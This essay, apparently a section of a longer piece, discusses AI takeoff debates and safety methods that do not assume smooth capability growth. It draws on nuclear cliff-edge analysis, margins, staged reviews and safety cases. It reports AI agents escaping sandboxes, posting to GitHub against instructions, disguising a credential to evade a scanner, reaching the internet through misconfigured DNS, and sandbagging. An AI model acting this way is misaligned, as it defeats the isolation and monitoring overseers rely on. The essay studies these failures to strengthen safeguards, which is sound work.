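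A jump can also be predictable. Grace points out that an observer could have foreseen the 1957 leap from the speed and range of earlier rockets, because a ballistic missile must fly extremely fast to cross an ocean. A predictable jump may be safer than a smooth rise that nobody is measuring.

### Positions in late 2026

The two sides now disagree more about how steep AI progress will become than about whether AI capabilities will jump. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson, who built an influential model of gradual automation, assigned about a 25 per cent chance to a takeoff of less than a year and 50 per cent to one of less than three years. Both estimates assume that AGI arrives by 2100. Takeoff here means the time from AI that can do a fifth of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that can do them all.

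Davidson also co-wrote the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. This definition does not require a discontinuity. They consider an explosion possible and expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, but they say the gains from automation are not yet large enough to start one. They argue that governments should prepare now because ordinary policymaking would be too slow once an explosion began.

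Their evidence supports Christiano's expectation that AI would become a useful research assistant before it became overwhelmingly powerful. But the intermediate stage may be short. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (October 2026) is more cautious about such an explosion. It argues that AI's help with research so far does not show that AI could keep improving itself with little human direction, and that limits on computing power, energy or data could hold the process back.

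Chan and colleagues accept that experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow the effects of even superhuman AI. Yudkowsky also expects institutions to slow AI's economic effects, but this does not reassure him. Slow adoption gives society time to adapt if AI's influence depends on people choosing to use it, but if a system can cause harm without being adopted, slow adoption only means that economic statistics do not reflect its growing abilities.

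## Safety reasoning that does not depend on smoothness

No one in the takeoff debate can predict how large the next jump in a developer's models' abilities will be. Randomized smoothing removes jumps from a classifier's answers by averaging, but developers can't average over models they haven't built. They can still make safety arguments that allow for jumps. These arguments also need assumptions, but weaker ones than a known limit on how fast abilities change.

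### Margins for rare, large jumps

Suppose a developer's models gain 1 unit of dangerous ability per generation on average. Before training each new model, the developer strengthens its safeguards until they could handle 6 units more than the last model showed. This margin equals six generations of average growth, but a single jump of more than 6 units would exceed it before anyone could test the model. The average does not determine how likely such a jump is.

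If the chance of a jump larger than x is e^(−x), the average jump is 1 and the chance of exceeding 6 is about 0.25 per cent. Over ten generations, the risk of at least one such jump is 1 − (1 − e^(−6))^10, or about 2.5 per cent. If the chance is (1 + x)^(−2) instead, the average is still 1, but one jump in 49 exceeds 6, and the risk over ten generations is about 19 per cent. Statisticians call the second distribution heavy-tailed, because very large values are rare but not negligible. To reduce its risk to 2.5 per cent, the developer needs a margin of about 19, found by solving (1 + m)^(−2) = e^(−6) for m.

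| Margin | Ten-generation risk, e^(−x) | Ten-generation risk, (1 + x)^(−2) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 48% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 19% |
| 12 | 0.006% | 6% |
| 19 | practically zero | 2.5% |

The developer could rarely tell from its own records which distribution applies, because the largest jump in ten generations is typically about 2.7 units with the first and 2.9 with the second. If the developer knows only the average jump, it has to allow for a distribution in which one jump in six reaches 6 units. The risk of at least one such jump in ten generations is then 84 per cent.

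In AI Impacts' study of other technologies, about a sixth of the events that caused jumps clearly moved a trend more than a century ahead of where its earlier rate of progress would have put it. This suggests that the distribution of jump sizes has a heavy tail, although the researchers looked for trends with jumps in them.

This method replaces a limit on the largest jump with the assumption that future jumps come from the same distribution as past ones. A new training method can break that assumption, as reinforcement learning did in 2024. Nuclear engineers partly allow for this kind of ignorance with safety margins, which the OECD describes as including room for insufficient knowledge.

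The drawback is that safeguards have to be ready much earlier. A margin of 19 units instead of 6 means preparing for abilities that, on the average trend, are 13 generations further away. In the worked example, if a unit is 5 points of the cyberattack score, 19 units is 95 points. The threshold is 60, so even a model that scored zero would need the stronger safeguards.

### Searching for cliff edges

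Margins can also be too small because a system fails abruptly in conditions that nobody examined. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a cliff edge effect in a nuclear plant as a severely abnormal condition caused by "an abrupt transition from one status of a facility to another" after a small change in a parameter or input. A flood that stops a centimetre below a generator room door does no damage, but one that rises slightly higher can cut off a reactor's backup power. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the IAEA revised its design requirements to place more emphasis on margins against such effects.

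Its guide to safety analysis describes how engineers look for them:

1. They simulate an accident and identify the parameters that affect the result most.
2. They vary these parameters systematically to find the values that leave the smallest margin.
3. They show that realistically foreseeable changes do not lead to a cliff edge, and that physical barriers still hold under more pessimistic assumptions.

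The guide warns that changing one parameter at a time can mislead, because the effects of several changes may add up or cancel out. It also concedes that engineers can examine only a limited number of parameters. Finding cliff edges in simulations is still a research topic. *Investigation of the Applicability of the System Reliability Analysis Method* (Ryzhov, Svitelman and colleagues, 2026) tested one technique for severe accidents.

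Engineers can tolerate an abrupt change if they know where it occurs. When a fuel rod transfers too much heat to the water around it, steam can form an insulating film on its surface, and the rod's temperature rises sharply. *«Cliff Edge Effects» in Safety Justification and Operation of NPP Units* does not count this as a cliff edge, because control systems reduce the reactor's power or shut the reactor down before it happens. The paper also describes a previously unknown effect involving deposits on the rods, which the plant's existing design could handle.

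An AI developer could run a similar search on a finished model, varying parameters such as running time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model instructed to post its results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in, and then posted the results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. Earlier models had given up, and a half-hour test would have found nothing wrong with the new model either.

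The developer could also vary the tools, the number of agents, the wording of the prompt and the amount of fine-tuning. This search should reveal abrupt changes like the large drop in Claude Fable 5.2's cheating after peralice added one sentence. The safeguards need to be tested in the same way. Nuclear engineers routinely assume that one component of the safety systems fails during an accident. An AI developer could similarly switch off its monitor or delay the human response to see how much worse the result gets.

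Combinations of settings quickly become too numerous to test. With ten parameters and three settings each, there are 59,049 combinations. Testing a baseline, every single change and every pair of changes takes only 201 runs, but misses any failure that needs three or more changes at once.

The search also has to run on a real model, so it covers only the current model, whereas reactor engineers can use simulations built on known physics. The developer can approximate a stronger model by helping the current one, for example by having an expert carry out a step that the model fails. If the model can then complete the rest of a cyberattack, a small improvement may be enough to make its successor dangerous. Even with this help, the search can find a cliff edge only if it lies along a parameter somebody thought to vary and is wide enough for a test to hit, and neither would be true of a planted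 trigger phrase.

### Reversing the burden of proof

Under the usual rule, a developer adds safeguards once it finds that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires the company to reduce the risks sufficiently before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" level. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied the opposite rule to Claude Opus 4. It could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft of its weights and with safeguards aimed at weapons-related requests, although it had not established that the model could give such help.

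The two rules can give different results when a score is uncertain. Suppose a model scores 50 on a test with a margin of error of 12 points, and the threshold is 60. The usual rule requires no safeguards because the best estimate is below 60, but the reversed rule requires them because the true value could be 62. A developer can widen the margin to allow for abilities its testers failed to bring out.

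If safeguards apply only after a test finds a dangerous ability, a developer that wants to avoid them gains from a weak test. Requiring safeguards until a test rules the ability out also gives that developer a reason to test well, because the test must be accurate enough to convince people. A model can still defeat this requirement by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on the test.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that by December 2025 the company was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was strengthening its safeguards, partly because of preliminary evidence that its model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that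 level. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. If OpenAI had waited for this confirmation, it would have started strengthening its safeguards at least two weeks later.

The reversed rule does not require a forecast of when a model will cross the threshold, but it requires safeguards that work against whatever ability the model turns out to have. Anthropic still had to rule out that Opus 4 needed the next, stricter level of protection, so a large enough jump in capability could have passed both levels at once. The rule also protects only against dangers someone has listed.

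Legitimate users bear much of the burden. If 10 of a million requests are malicious and a filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it turns away about 10,000 harmless requests to stop at most 10 harmful ones. That can be worthwhile to prevent biological weapons, but it would be hard to justify for every conceivable danger. Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI expected its new system to use about a fifth as much as the model activity it monitors.

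### Smaller steps with a review at each stage

A developer that cannot predict a jump in capability can arrange to discover it while the model still has little power to do harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides the handling of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

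| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff projects, with access to the internet, Slack and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Tasks for the public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

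During research, this approach does not depend on how fast the model improves, as long as the model cannot escape. That is a weaker assumption than a limit on the size of every jump, but it did not hold in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent used a misconfigured DNS service, which translates website names into network addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the job took 2.5 hours.

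OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It has since built a central control system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞, but a person still has to give the order. For conservative analyses of reactor accidents, the IAEA suggests assuming that operators do nothing useful in the control room for the first 30 minutes. By that standard, OpenAI would have to show that its agents cannot do serious harm before anyone reacts. Its monitors now also halt a job automatically when they detect that a model has reached the internet, which reduces its dependence on people.

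Internal deployment can reveal problems that tests miss. The long-running model that posted to GitHub also tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it for using an access credential, it split the credential into two disguised fragments and rejoined them later. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, and added a monitor that examines whole sessions instead of single actions.

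OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out, so the low severity of the missed actions may partly reflect luck.

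OpenAI combines several layers of protection so that if one fails, the others can still prevent harm. If four layers each fail independently in 10 per cent of cases, all four fail in 1 case in 10,000. But if something defeats all four together in 1 per cent of cases, the total risk is about 1 per cent, a hundred times higher. A jump in ability could defeat them together, because a model that becomes much better at computer security may also be better at escaping isolation, deceiving its monitor and recognising tests.

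Developers can also train models in smaller steps. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* reports that in August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller-scale training and evaluation. In the worked example, suppose the developer tests four times during the doubling that raises the score from 40 to 65. If the rise is steady, the developer sees scores of about 46, 53 and 59 before the model crosses the threshold of 60. If the whole rise happens between two tests, the extra tests don't prevent the crossing, but the model is still in isolation when the next test reveals it.

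Reviews and pauses take time and can create the overhang that Larsen and colleagues fear. Reviews also work only if it is possible to fail them. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* reports finding neither numbers nor a solid framework for when a developer can resume after a pause. Companies usually require risk to fall to "an acceptable level" without defining that level. The post mentions a proposal by Alaga and Schuett to set a stricter standard for resuming than for pausing, though this too leaves open what counts as adequate. Outsiders could make the reviews more rigorous. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company.

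### Limiting what a surprise can do

A developer can also increase the safety margin, (T − D(x₀)) / L, by raising T, the level at which an ability becomes dangerous. If better defences raise T from 60 to 75, the unexpected jump from 40 to 65 no longer crosses it, even though the forecast was just as wrong.

Restricting access is the quickest way to do this. OpenAI offers its strongest cybersecurity and life-science abilities only to defenders and researchers it has vetted, through its Daybreak and Rosalind programmes. This reduces the number of possible attackers, but the company must rely on its vetting and on preventing theft of the weights. It also excludes legitimate users who cannot get through the vetting.

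Reversibility limits how long a mistake can continue. If 10,000 agents each take one action every ten seconds, they take 35,000 actions in 35 seconds and 9 million in 2.5 hours. A developer can give agents temporary credentials, keep backups they cannot access, and require approval for irreversible actions, but it cannot recall published model weights.

Information is also hard to take back. OpenAI quickly withdrew its model's unauthorised GitHub post, which described a faster way to train a small language model. Other participants in the public contest had already seen the post, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. That disclosure was harmless, but instructions for a cyberattack could spread the same way.

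Defences in society help even if the surprise comes from another company's model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI currently gives cyber defenders a temporary advantage, and that they should use it to find and fix weaknesses before strong offensive abilities become widely available. Vaccines, disease surveillance and screening of DNA orders could similarly help prepare for biological threats. These measures require far less knowledge of future models, but they assume that the damage has some limit and that defences will be ready in time. Governments and companies also have to pay for them before knowing which ones they will need.

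### Writing the assumption into the safety case

Even with these precautions, a developer will usually rely on some expectation about the next model. The developer can at least state that expectation in its safety case and specify what would show it to be false.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is not strictly true but may be true enough for the decision at hand. They want developers to search for these simplifications and show that each one is true enough. The assumption that progress is smooth is a good candidate. In their trial, they built a safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code. One challenge they considered was that capabilities might grow during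 the period the safety case covers.

In the worked example, the developer could state that the cyberattack score rises by at most 5 points per doubling of compute for every model trained before a certain date. It would then test the model four times per doubling and stop training if the score rose significantly faster. Lee and colleagues propose connecting such claims to live measurements, so that new test results update the safety case automatically.

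Such tests would catch a break in slope well before the score reached 60, but they would reveal a sudden 25-point jump only after the score had passed 60, so the developer would still have to rely on isolation. A known internal precursor, like Howe's for copying, could give earlier warning.

The limit also has to tolerate measurement error. If the true score rises by 4 points between two tests and the measured rise has a random error of 2 points, an alarm set at 5 goes off falsely in 31 per cent of cases. An alarm set at 8 goes off falsely in only 2 per cent, but takes longer to detect a real change. Staff who see a false alarm about a third of the time will probably start to ignore it.

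In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each level of capability brings new complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. This new complexity is a good reason not to trust a safety case for long, and to record its assumptions so that people know which conclusions to withdraw when an assumption fails.

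### Unlimited surprise and the price of precaution

Someone who doubts smoothness can object that these methods do not remove the problem. With a heavy tail, every finite margin leaves some chance of a breach, and a sufficiently capable model could defeat isolation, monitoring and society's defences together. Google DeepMind, by contrast, argues that protecting against arbitrary jumps would take too many resources. Precaution can also harm safety, for instance by keeping a useful tool from people who defend computer networks or letting a less careful competitor take the lead.

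Nuclear engineers also plan for only a limited amount of surprise. For many accident analyses, the IAEA describes a typical requirement of at least 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of the calculated results meet the safety criteria. The standard is stricter for the worst outcomes, such as a large release of radioactive material, where engineers have to show that the conditions leading to them are "practically eliminated", meaning physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely. An AI developer could likewise accept some risk of small failures and concentrate its precautions on irreversible harms.

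Whether safeguards are worth their cost depends on how capability jumps are distributed. Suppose a breach would do 100 units of damage over ten generations, and safeguards that would prevent it cost 5. With a margin of 6, the expected damage is 2.5 under the first distribution and 19 under the heavy-tailed one, so the safeguards are worth their cost only under the second. A developer that cannot tell which distribution applies should adopt the safeguards if it gives the heavy-tailed one more than about a 16 per cent chance.

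This calculation can justify almost any precaution if the imagined damage is large enough, so it should start from specific evidence. Anthropic had seen its models improve at weapons-related tasks before it applied the stronger safeguards to Opus 4, and the new restrictions on use covered only a narrow set of requests. Vetted access can further reduce the burden of a precaution by letting defenders use an ability that the public does not yet have.

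None of this helps if a single training run might produce a system that no safeguard could contain. A developer that takes this possibility seriously has a reason not to start the run unless it can show that such an outcome is extremely unlikely. OpenAI accepts that development may at some point have to slow or stop, and wants international agreement on how to decide when.
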